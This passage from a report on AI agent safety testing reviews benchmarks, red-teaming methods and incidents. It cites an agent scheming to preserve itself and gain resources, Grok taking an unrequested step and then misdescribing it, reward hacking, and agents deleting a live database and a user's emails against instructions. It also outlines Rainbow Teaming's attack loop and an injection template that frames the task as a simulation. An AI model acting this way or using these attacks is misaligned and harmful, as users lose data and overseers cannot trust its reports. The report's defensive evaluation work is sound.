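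| Realism of the environment | Sandboxed 34; containerised 4; live systems 1; simulated by a language model 1 |
| What the agent can do | Fixed set of tools 26; open-ended tools 7; planning with memory 6; text only 1 |
| Scoring | Rules 28; language model as judge 7; a mixture 4; human-written rubrics 1 |
| What counts as a failure | A single action 16; a pattern of behaviour 11; the final outcome 10; an underlying tendency 3 |
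| Treatment of usefulness | Not measured 24; reported separately 12; combined with safety 3; refusals of harmless requests 1 |

A "sandboxed" benchmark here gives the agent isolated, often synthetic tools, while a containerised benchmark runs real software on a sealed-off machine. All nine multi-agent benchmarks are sandboxed and give the agents a fixed set of tools. The three benchmarks on harm to an agent's surroundings all use simulated robots, mostly in households, so damage to digital systems gets little testing.

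Small changes in a benchmark's setup can greatly change the result. In one of the 40 benchmarks, which measures whether agents scheme to preserve themselves or acquire resources, removing one tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. Developers who tested only without that tool would have found almost no scheming.

Li and colleagues also argue that more realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour, but their evidence for this is weak. They compare OpenAgentSafety, which runs real tools, with ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools. OpenAgentSafety found unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of its risky tasks, while the safest agent in ToolEmu failed 23.9% of the time. The two benchmarks appeared about two years apart and tested different models on different tasks, and the ToolEmu figure is for the safest agent only. Isolating the effect of realism would require running the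 same models on the same tasks in both environments.

The 24 benchmarks with no measure of usefulness have a more clear-cut problem, because an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score on them. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injection attacks, found a less extreme case when it tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with PIGuard, a defence against prompt injection. PIGuard cut the success rate of a fixed attack to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. A safety-only benchmark using only the fixed attack would have missed both this drop and the 8.2% success rate of the generated attacks.

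Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) recommends scoring safety and task success separately, because an agent can finish its task and still share private data with people who should not have it. An agent can also appear safe because it lacks the skill to do harm. WASP, another of the 40 benchmarks, found that injected instructions at least partly diverted web agents in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to complete the attacker's goal. A more capable agent with the same weakness might succeed.

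### A safety instruction lost in a summary

Li and colleagues found no benchmark for what happens when an agent shortens its own memory during ordinary work. Seven benchmarks do cover memory, so an auditor with a checklist would mark the topic as covered. Six of the seven deal only with memory, and in all six the danger comes from an attacker, usually one who plants false or malicious content.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and an agent that works for hours will fill it. The software around the agent then replaces the original text with a summary of the work so far, a process called compaction, and the agent carries on. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox and to check before deleting anything. If the summary keeps the task but omits the condition, the agent will have no record in its context that it must check before deleting.

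This has already caused damage outside the laboratory. In February 2026, Summer Yue posted about an OpenClaw agent that rapidly deleted emails from an inbox despite an instruction to confirm before acting. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to compaction. We can't estimate how often this failure happens from a single post.

A related experiment by Hadeliya and colleagues found that refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens. That failure is different because the instruction is still in the context. To tell the two apart, a tester could put a safety instruction early in a long task, force a compaction and then give the agent a chance to break the rule. If the agent breaks it, the tester can check whether the summary still contains the instruction. If it does, the agent ignored the instruction; otherwise, the compaction probably caused the failure. Running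 the same task without a compaction would show how often the agent breaks the rule anyway.

Li and colleagues found this gap by asking which kinds of memory failure the seven benchmarks had in common. The counts per risk could not have revealed it.

### Exam questions against an EU list

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how many questions in popular benchmarks test each of 22 traits listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which accompanies the AI Act. The list has 13 capabilities that could make a model dangerous, such as skill at hacking, and nine propensities, meaning things a model tends to do, such as discriminate.

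The researchers chose five commonly used benchmarks from the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard questions written by experts, for a total of 194,955 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each question with all the traits it tests. To check the labels, experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. Gemini's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, higher than that of the other two models the team tried.

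On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions tested the tendency to hallucinate (to state false information as fact), 31.2% tested reliability and 17.2% tested discriminatory bias. These percentages overlap because a question can have several labels. Autonomy had five questions in total, weapons capabilities 17 and offensive hacking 31. Five traits had none:

- evading human oversight
- self-replication or self-improvement
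- automated AI research
- collusion with other AI systems
- conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems

The large percentages overstate coverage. MMLU, a collection of exam questions, supplied more than 88,000 of the questions on hallucination because the judge treated almost any factual question as a test of it. TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to draw out false statements, supplied 738. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also report that 88.2% of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, one of the EU's four main systemic risks, but that figure combines hallucination, bias and three other traits. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test manipulation, persuasion or deception directly.

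Gemini appears to have mislabelled many of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It marked 1,852 of the 2,500 as tests of whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully, and none in the other five benchmarks. It also marked 1,852 as tests of hallucination and 1,855 as tests of reliability, so it probably gave nearly the same questions all three labels. It is hard to see how so many expert knowledge questions could reveal an inclination to do harm, though Prandi and colleagues take the first figure as a sign of the exam's forward-looking design.

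The zeros are more believable, because 89% of the questions come from MMLU and BBQ (a test of social bias), and nobody would expect either to test for self-replication. The expert check adds little support, since a sample of 597 would contain few or no examples of such rare traits even if the full set had some.

For the same reason, the zeros are weak evidence about the field as a whole. The team's survey listed tests by SecureBio among those that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and including them would presumably have raised the count for biological weapons. Li and colleagues' catalogue has specialised benchmarks for three of the five traits with a count of zero. RepliBench measures the skills an agent would need to copy itself, SHADE-Arena tests whether an agent can carry out hidden sabotage while being monitored, and ColludeBench and Colosseum test for collusion. RepliBench and SHADE-Arena had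 both appeared by June 2025, two months before *Bench-2-CoP*. The catalogue has no benchmark for AI research, but it excludes tests that measure only capability. Poor coordination between AI systems is still a likely gap, since Li and colleagues found no benchmark for failures that spread from one agent to the next.

The zeros in *Bench-2-CoP* therefore support only the conclusion that a company that offered regulators these six benchmarks alone would have almost no evidence about loss of control, whatever its scores. As with the six attack benchmarks, companies' private tests may cover more.

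### English prompts written by researchers

*SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, contains the broadest count of languages, though that count is now mainly of historical interest. The paper reviews 144 open text datasets, published between June 2018 and December 2024, for evaluating or improving the safety of language models. The team put an initial list of 44 online, received 51 more from other researchers, and found the last 49 by following references.

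Of the 144 datasets, 113 (78%) were entirely in English. Ten were entirely in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one each. The other 16 combined English with at least one other language. One of these covered 106 languages, but did so by machine translation from English. The remaining 143 datasets together covered 31 languages.

Translation fills only part of this gap. It can show whether a model that refuses a request in English also refuses it in Swahili, but not whether the model recognises a slur or scam that exists only in Kenya. Röttger and colleagues therefore point to datasets such as AyaRedTeaming, whose developers built it with local people for particular languages and cultures.

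Very few of the datasets were based on real conversations. About half were written by hand, mostly by the people who published them. Of the 102 datasets released from 2023 on, 21 consisted entirely of text from language models. More than half of the datasets released in 2024 reused older data. Jailbreak datasets, which are growing in number, may imitate skilled attackers fairly well, but a vulnerable person who asks for dangerous advice without bad intent will write quite differently.

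A published dataset closes a gap in a test suite only when someone uses it. Röttger and colleagues checked the release documents of 29 leading models in July 2024. Sixteen reported some safety results, and 13 used open datasets, only 14 between them. The five most popular all dated from 2020 or 2022, although 70% of the datasets in the review were newer than that.

Agent testing also seems to have the language problem. In March 2026, Li and colleagues found no agent benchmark that systematically tests how safety judgements vary between languages, cultures or legal systems. They described current definitions of harm as overwhelmingly Western and centred on English.

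### Whether one benchmark can stand in for another

Li and colleagues tested whether different agent safety benchmarks give similar results. A developer with limited time might assume this about injection benchmarks and run only one. The study ran or collected results for 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures compliance with harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure indirect prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target. The table gives scores for seven of the models. Higher scores are meant to indicate less safe behavior.

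| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

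The team compared the four rankings using Kendall's *W*. Each benchmark ranks the models, and each model's ranks are then added up. If the benchmarks agree, the totals spread far apart, and if they disagree, the totals bunch together. For *m* benchmarks and *n* models without ties,

*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. A value of 1 means identical rankings. For the 11 models with complete results, Li and colleagues report *W* = 0.10 with *p* = 0.94, which is no more agreement than random rankings would produce.

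InjecAgent contributes almost nothing to this result because 10 of the 11 models tie at zero on it. The test therefore depends mostly on three benchmarks, each for a different risk. If those three disagreed, that would be a good reason to test each risk separately, but it would be weak evidence about whether two injection benchmarks are interchangeable.

The AgentDojo column is also strange, because three of the strongest models in the group scored 1.00, meaning the hidden instructions succeeded in every case, yet the same models resisted every attack on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues explain that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones.

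Another possibility is that the column is inverted. The team calculated it as 1 minus "security", a term with two opposite readings. In the original benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the security function checks whether the attacker's goal has been met, so 1 minus its average would be the share of attacks that the model resisted. The team appears to have used the version in Inspect Evals, a test library linked to the UK's AI Security Institute. That version's documentation defines security as the agent avoiding the attacker's goal, but then describes it in brackets as the attack success rate, which is the opposite.

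Other results make perfect scores for the attacker hard to believe. Inspect Evals measured attack success of 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% for GPT-4o, both older models. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded no more than 6% of the time against six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Some of the attacker's goals also take several steps, so even an agent that tried to follow every hidden instruction would probably fail to complete a few. Debenedetti and colleagues report that GPT-4o never completed one such goal, which was to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details.

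Li and colleagues point out that models rank similarly across AgentDojo's settings, such as banking and travel. Comparing settings is a good check for noise, but it cannot detect a reversal, because a reversal would flip the rankings in every setting.

Llama 4 Maverick's results are the best evidence that the column isn't reversed. If it were, hidden instructions would have succeeded against the model only 8% of the time on AgentDojo, compared with 42% on InjecAgent, where it did far worse than any other model. The model may have been too weak to finish AgentDojo's longer attacks, which would explain the gap, but this is a guess. The question can't be settled from the scores alone, but someone with the raw logs could settle it by finding one successful attack and checking whether its security value is 1 or 0.

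The headline result depends heavily on the answer. Recalculating *W* from the rounded scores, with a correction for ties, gives about 0.19 for the column as printed, which still shows no sign of agreement. Reversing the column gives about 0.56, with *p* at about 0.01. Among the 11 models in the calculation, Grok 4.20 would go from the safest on AgentDojo to the least safe on all four benchmarks, and the most striking contradictions between the benchmarks' scores would disappear. But this apparent agreement would be fragile, because without Grok, *W* falls to about 0.36 and *p* rises to about 0.17, too weak to rule out chance with so few models.

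Two models' scores are better evidence that one injection test cannot replace another, and they do not depend on the disputed column. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0.00 on InjecAgent. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect attacks on tasks involving court filings and confidential emails succeeded 58% to 59% of the time against GPT-5.4 and about 10% to 13% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6. A developer who ran only InjecAgent would have seen no difference between the two models.

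A single model's results can vary just as much across settings. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card, reported that injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

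## Searching for failures that no list names

In a search without a list, a person or program writes an input, the system under test responds, and a judge decides whether the response is a failure. The result guides the next input. Such a search finds only what the writer can think of and the judge can recognise, and in most methods somebody also chooses the goal in advance.

A loop that rewards only success tends to produce small variations on an attack that already works, because they are the easiest way to succeed again. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a search with a single harmfulness score can keep selecting the same family of attacks. A tester looking for gaps learns little from more variations within that family. Several methods therefore reward diversity as well as success, and *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive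 LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists some of them, including one that gives a bonus for novelty.

### Rewarding difference as well as success

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, were the first to attack language models with quality-diversity search, a technique from evolutionary computing. It divides the possible solutions into cells and looks for the best one in each. If *d*(*x*) is the cell that prompt *x* belongs to and *f*(*x*) is how well the prompt works, then for every cell *z* the search tries to reach

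best(*z*) = max { *f*(*x*) : *d*(*x*) = *z* }

In Rainbow Teaming the cells form a grid of ten kinds of risk, such as self-harm, by ten styles of attack, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. After filling the grid with first attempts, the program repeats six steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the grid at random, say one about planning a crime that uses role play.
2. Pick a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompt is weak, say fraud with misspellings.
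3. Have a language model, the mutator, rewrite the prompt once to change the risk and once to change the style.
4. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the old one's.
5. Send it to the target model.
6. Have a judge model compare the reply with the reply to the cell's current prompt. The prompt that drew the more unsafe reply keeps the cell.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against two other small models of the time. The search did worse when it wrote every prompt from scratch or rewrote prompts only within their own cell. An attack that works for one kind of harm often needs only small changes to work for another.

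Without step 4, the success rate rose to 99%, but the grid filled up with near copies. A measure of shared wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79, where 1 means identical prompts. A tester who looked only at the success rate would have preferred this less informative search.

Samvelyan and colleagues also used the prompts they found to retrain Llama 2-chat 7B. On 300 prompts from the same kind of search that were held out of training, the prompts' success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran a new search against the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new grid worked, so testing with only the old prompts would have made the problem look solved.

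The method can find a working prompt for a cell where nobody had one, but it cannot add a row to the grid, because people choose the risks and styles beforehand. Samvelyan and colleagues list this as a limitation. *Incremental Speciation* tries to avoid the grid by grouping prompts by their text as the search runs. But *Active Attacks* (2025) found that prompts could score as diverse by text distance and still concentrate on a few categories of harm. It proposes measuring the spread across categories instead, which again requires a list. Testers have to choose between a measure of difference tied to known categories and one that may reward prompts that are only reworded.

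The judge also limits which failures the search can find. In Rainbow Teaming's safety experiments, the same model, Llama 2 70B, served as both mutator and judge. If that model fails to detect a kind of harm, it is unlikely to write a prompt that elicits it or to select one when judging. The team scored the final grid with other models, which can reveal prompts wrongly counted as successes but cannot recover prompts that the judge rejected.

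Even the number of successes depends on the judge. When the team aimed the search at 100 specific harmful behaviours, Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text, identified 66 working jailbreaks. A second classifier, built for those behaviours, identified 8. In a separate cybersecurity experiment, the automatic judge rated every prompt successful against all four target models, while human experts agreed on only 80% to 94% of the prompts.

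### Agents that invent the scenario

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, explores whole scenarios instead of single prompts. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. One model, the auditor, plays the user, simulates the results of tool calls made by the model being tested, and steers the conversation. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception. In a first run with 111 seeds and 14 models, Anthropic drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, whistleblowing and help with misuse.

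Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, including some on collusion between AI systems, which none of the questions in Prandi and colleagues' audit tested. Two auditor models ran all 181 seeds against each target, and three judges scored every transcript, giving each target 1,086 scores. A second auditor may succeed with a scenario that the first handles badly. Extra judges help only when one of them misreads a transcript, since all three read the same ones.

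Petri can find failures that its scoring list does not name. Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users, and when Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that the model repeatedly took a step nobody had asked for and then misdescribed it when questioned. Petri scores unprompted action and deception separately, and the researchers connected the two only by reading the conversations.

A model that realises it is in a test may behave better than it would in real use. To make its tests harder to recognise, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a filter that sends unrealistic auditor messages back for revision. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested. The changes also made the planted opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some models missed them. A lower score can therefore mean that a model behaved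 better or that it never noticed the opportunity, in which case the scenario did not test the behaviour. Someone has to check the transcripts to tell which.

Petri can show that a behaviour occurs, but its scores say little about how often, since they depend on how many seeds happen to invite it. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a companion tool for measuring frequency. It works in four stages:

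1. A model studies a written description of the behaviour.
2. A model invents scenarios that might bring it out.
3. A model plays the scenarios out with the target, acting as both user and tools.
4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The headline figure is the share that score at least 7.

To test Bloom, the team secretly instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, one at a time, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. The tenth was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often. Scores from the best judge model, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts.

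These are good results for a tool that is given a description of what to look for, but they don't cover behaviours that nobody has described to it. They also depend on which model plays the scenarios. One planted behaviour was exaggerated, growing enthusiasm. The altered and ordinary models scored only about one point apart on it when GPT-5 played the scenarios, but about six points apart when other models did. A team that used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the altered model hardly showed the behaviour.

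Work in 2026 has extended both tools and exposed more of their limits. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that an independent nonprofit took over Petri in May, when version 3.0 came out. *ANCHOR* (2026) applies the approach to agents that work through a command line, with auditors that play malicious users. It argues that a new tool is needed because existing auditors either refuse to play such a part or fail to get harmful results, which makes the target look safer than it is. This blind spot comes from the auditor's own safety training.

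*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) shows how easily an audit's result can change. The study gave Petri's auditor a real open-source codebase to work with, which earlier research had found makes scenarios more realistic. Scores for reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task, fell from 4.8 to 1.3 out of 10 for one pairing of auditor and target, and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. Two other pairings scored at the bottom of the scale with and without the codebase. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the targets behave better in realistic settings or the codebase made the auditor worse at drawing out the behaviour.

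*BLOOM-WILT* (2026), an extension of Bloom, acknowledges that scenarios the auditor cannot generate go untested. Using auditors and judges from different companies should help, though models trained on similar text may still miss the same things. People can also read a random sample of transcripts, including low-scoring ones, since those will contain any failures the judge doesn't recognise.

### A competition with 464 attackers

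A crowd of people produces more varied ideas than a few models. In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan invited the public to hijack AI agents with indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants competing for a share of $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios.

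In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of data, such as an email or a comment in a code file, and tried to make the agent carry out one harmful action. To succeed, an attack usually had to pass two checks. A program verified that the agent had carried out the action, and a language model verified that the agent's final message to the user gave no sign of it. The second check matters because most users read only that message.

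Under these rules, participants achieved the attacker's goal 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. This attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which are now outdated. Despite its low rate, Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the published rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37.

Published accounts give different totals. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) took part in the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* mentions more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants. The introduction to Dziemian and colleagues' paper gives more than 240,000. The paper's exact count, after removing identical attacks on the same model and scenario, is 271,588, which is consistent with both. CAISI confirms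 that attackers succeeded against all 13 models at least once, but it gives no success rates. The range of 0.5% to 8.5% therefore comes only from the paper, which leaves out the four scenarios of an opening round.

The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and submit the attack for judging only if it seemed promising. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 12.8% succeeded. Participants could also see the earlier conversation, whereas real attackers often cannot see that or the agent's response. But real attackers may get several turns to influence the agent, while participants had only one per attempt. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

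The most useful find for a test suite was a template that presents the situation to the agent as a simulation. With small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The next most versatile template worked in only eight scenarios, although the paper's summary describes several "universal attack strategies" that transfer across 21. One participant contributed all 63 successful attacks in the leading group, so a smaller competition could easily have missed the simulation template.

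Attacks that broke the more resistant models tended to break less resistant ones too. The team reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester with a limited budget may therefore learn more by attacking the most resistant model available and then rerunning the successful attacks on other models.

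In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) reports that successful attacks continued at a roughly constant rate. This shows that the models stayed vulnerable, but not that participants kept finding new kinds of attack. The count removes only exact duplicates, so a slightly reworded copy of an old attack counts as another success. Estimating what remains undiscovered would require counting the distinct kinds of attack found over time.

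Models trained to attack may now be better than the crowd at this task. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack a varied group of defending models while those models learned to resist. In scenarios from the same competition, it found more working attacks than the human participants had, although its training had used different goals and settings. The training run was about as large as some of OpenAI's biggest runs of that type, so few other testers could repeat it.

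GPT-Red's showcase attack imitates the target's own reasoning. This strategy also had the highest success rate in the competition, at 4.3%, so the model had at least partly rediscovered a strategy people already knew. Like the participants, it was given its goal and the place to put its attack. Both kinds of search can find new ways to make an agent leak a file, but neither is set up to look for other kinds of failure.

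### New attacks and repeated attempts

An earlier government test shows how much a weak attacker can mislead evaluators. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how staff used AgentDojo in January 2025 to test an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was then among the best at resisting the benchmark's existing attacks.

Together with the UK AI Security Institute, the team developed new attacks against this model using a random subset of the tasks in one simulated workplace. They then tested the attacks on the remaining tasks so that the result would not reflect attacks fitted to particular cases. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, such as banking, though nobody had designed them for those settings.

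The model, the tasks and the scoring were the same in both measurements, so the attacks account for the difference. A suite with only the old attacks would have missed most of the problem. Checking that suite against a list would not have revealed the gap, because indirect prompt injection was on the list and the suite already tested it.

CAISI also measured how repeating an attack affects its success rate. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so an attacker who fails once can try again. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% when each attack was tried once to 80% when it was tried 25 times.

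If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If every attack had the same chance of success on each attempt, *p* = 0.57, practically 100% would succeed within *k* = 25 attempts. The observed 80% is lower because the average combines attacks that nearly always work with others that nearly always fail. An attack with a 10% chance on each attempt would succeed within 25 attempts 93% of the time, but one with a 1% chance would succeed only 22% of the time. A tester therefore can't calculate the effect of repetition from an average and has to run the attempts.

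The average also hid differences in severity. The five tasks it covered ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, which was one of the more successful attacks and one of the most dangerous.

### What it costs to break a model

If a determined attacker can eventually break every model, testers learn more by measuring how much effort it takes than by asking whether it can be done. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies said the time attackers needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, although testers still broke every system.

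*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measures the effort in dollars. The team, from the nonprofit FAR.AI, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand. The team tried the attacks on requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

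Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they used three rounds:

1. Each attack faced eight requests per domain and needed to succeed on half.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests per domain, again with a pass mark of half.
3. The remaining attacks faced the full set of 72 requests per domain.

An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak, meaning one that an attacker can reuse for almost any request in that domain.

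| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The cost of finding a universal attack is roughly the price of testing one attack divided by the share of attacks that turn out to be universal, with a correction for redundant ones. That share was about one in 16 for Grok 4.5 and about one in 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a search finds nothing, the share may be zero, which would make the cost infinite, or it may only be small. Even after 1,000 failed attacks, the share could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Such a statistical bound gives a minimum cost, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*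 (2026) warns that it is "not a certificate of safety".

A price is easy to compare with a threat model, since almost any attacker can afford $58. But that figure is for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. It also excludes adaptive attacks, which adjust to the target's responses and which Timm and colleagues expect to work better against the strongest models. The two zeros therefore cover only fixed attacks, which understated the problem in CAISI's test.

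The expert found many more jailbreaks than the random search did, but both methods tended to succeed against the same models and in the same domains. Across the two weaker models and five domains, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert improved attacks on known weak points and did not uncover new ones. The expert worked with the same 67 building blocks as the random search, which partly explains this result. Still, the random search needed few resources and was nearly as good at finding where a model is weak.

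The counts are probably too low, because the automated judge missed 23.6% of the attacks that human labels marked as successful, while wrongly reporting success for only 2.3% of failed ones. The pass mark is 75%, so if the misses were spread evenly, an attack would need to work on about 98% of requests to pass. In biology the judge missed 33%, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67% and fail. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, since ten expert attacks did pass in biology on the older Grok 4.3. But the count of zero for Grok 4.5 in biology is still weaker evidence of improvement than it looks.

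### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in the kind of gap they can find.

| Method | Kind of gap it suits | Main cost | Realism | Repeatability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality-diversity search | Untested combinations of known risks and styles | Computing | Low: single prompts | High |
| Random mixing of known techniques | Weak points open to a low-skilled attacker | Computing | Low to medium: fixed attacks on the real service | High |
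| Auditing agents | Misbehaviour, with or without an attacker | Computing, and reading transcripts | Medium: simulated users and tools | Medium: scenarios vary between runs |
| Expert red team | An attacker too weak for the system | Days or weeks of skilled work | High if the team attacks the finished product | Low |
| Public competition | Techniques that a small team would not think of | Prizes, a platform and weeks of preparation | Depends on the scenarios | Low |

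A search that is hard to repeat is still useful, because the failures it finds can become fixed tests. Gray Swan turned the competition's successful attacks into a benchmark and plans to update it every quarter. Attacks need to be checked before they become tests, because many failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same models.

For most developers, it makes sense to start with cheap automated searches and bring in people where those find little. If a random search turns up dozens of jailbreaks, the developer already knows what needs fixing, and an expert would mostly confirm it. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, and skilled attackers with time to adapt can add the most in that case. An agent that handles private data or money probably warrants testing by such attackers whatever the automated searches find.

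Auditing agents are the better choice for finding harms rather than attacks, because a person can write a seed about almost anything in a few sentences. People from outside the security team, such as nurses for a medical product, could write some of the seeds. This takes little effort and brings in concerns that neither the developers nor their models would have thought of.

Comparing searches takes more than counting the failures each one finds. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) also records whether each failure recurs in independent trials and how much it differs from known attacks. Five new, repeatable failures are more useful to a test suite than 500 rewordings of an old jailbreak. A search that finds no such failures is still worth reporting, along with who or what searched, how many attempts they made and whether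 they could adapt.

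## Learning from real use, incidents and outside reports

Someone who runs a red-team search has to decide what to look for. Real use needs no such decision, because users bring requests that no tester would think to write, and some of the answers go wrong. A developer can turn a failure of this kind into a test in five steps:

1. Collect the failure, with as much of the original conversation, tools and settings as possible.
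2. Reconstruct the situation in a safe copy and check that the model fails there too.
3. Ask whether any test in the suite would have caught the failure.
4. If none would have, name the kind of gap: a missing risk, attack technique, condition or measurement, or too weak an attacker.
5. Write a test for the underlying weakness, and confirm that the model that failed in reality also fails the test.

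If the suite already had a suitable test and the model passed it, the developer needs to repair that test before adding another.

For the second step, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses a control, as in a scientific experiment. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. Reports attributed the deletion to the agent's development work and the live site sharing a database. The researchers built an offline copy of this setup, in which running the software's tests would wipe the live data, and a control copy that was identical except that it used a temporary database. Current models destroyed the data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

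The effect of the hazard on a given model is

*τ* = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed)

which here is about 0.5. Without the control, a tester could not tell whether the shared database caused the deletions or whether the models would have deleted the data anyway.

### Users' conversations

AI companies hold the largest record of real failures because their customers' conversations pass through their servers. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches this record without a predefined list of failures. AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, assess whether ChatGPT caused it, and group the failures by theme. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models.

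In one reported incident, a user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, in words that could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking first or making a backup, and the user reported losing all the data. A coding benchmark with clearly worded tasks would not reveal this failure because it has no ambiguous requests that cause permanent damage if misread.

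A search that starts from the user's mood tends to miss people who are happy with bad advice, as well as harm to anyone outside the conversation. In another case, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, in what looked like a romance scam. The judges noticed it only because the user's own messages sounded distressed, and Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch".

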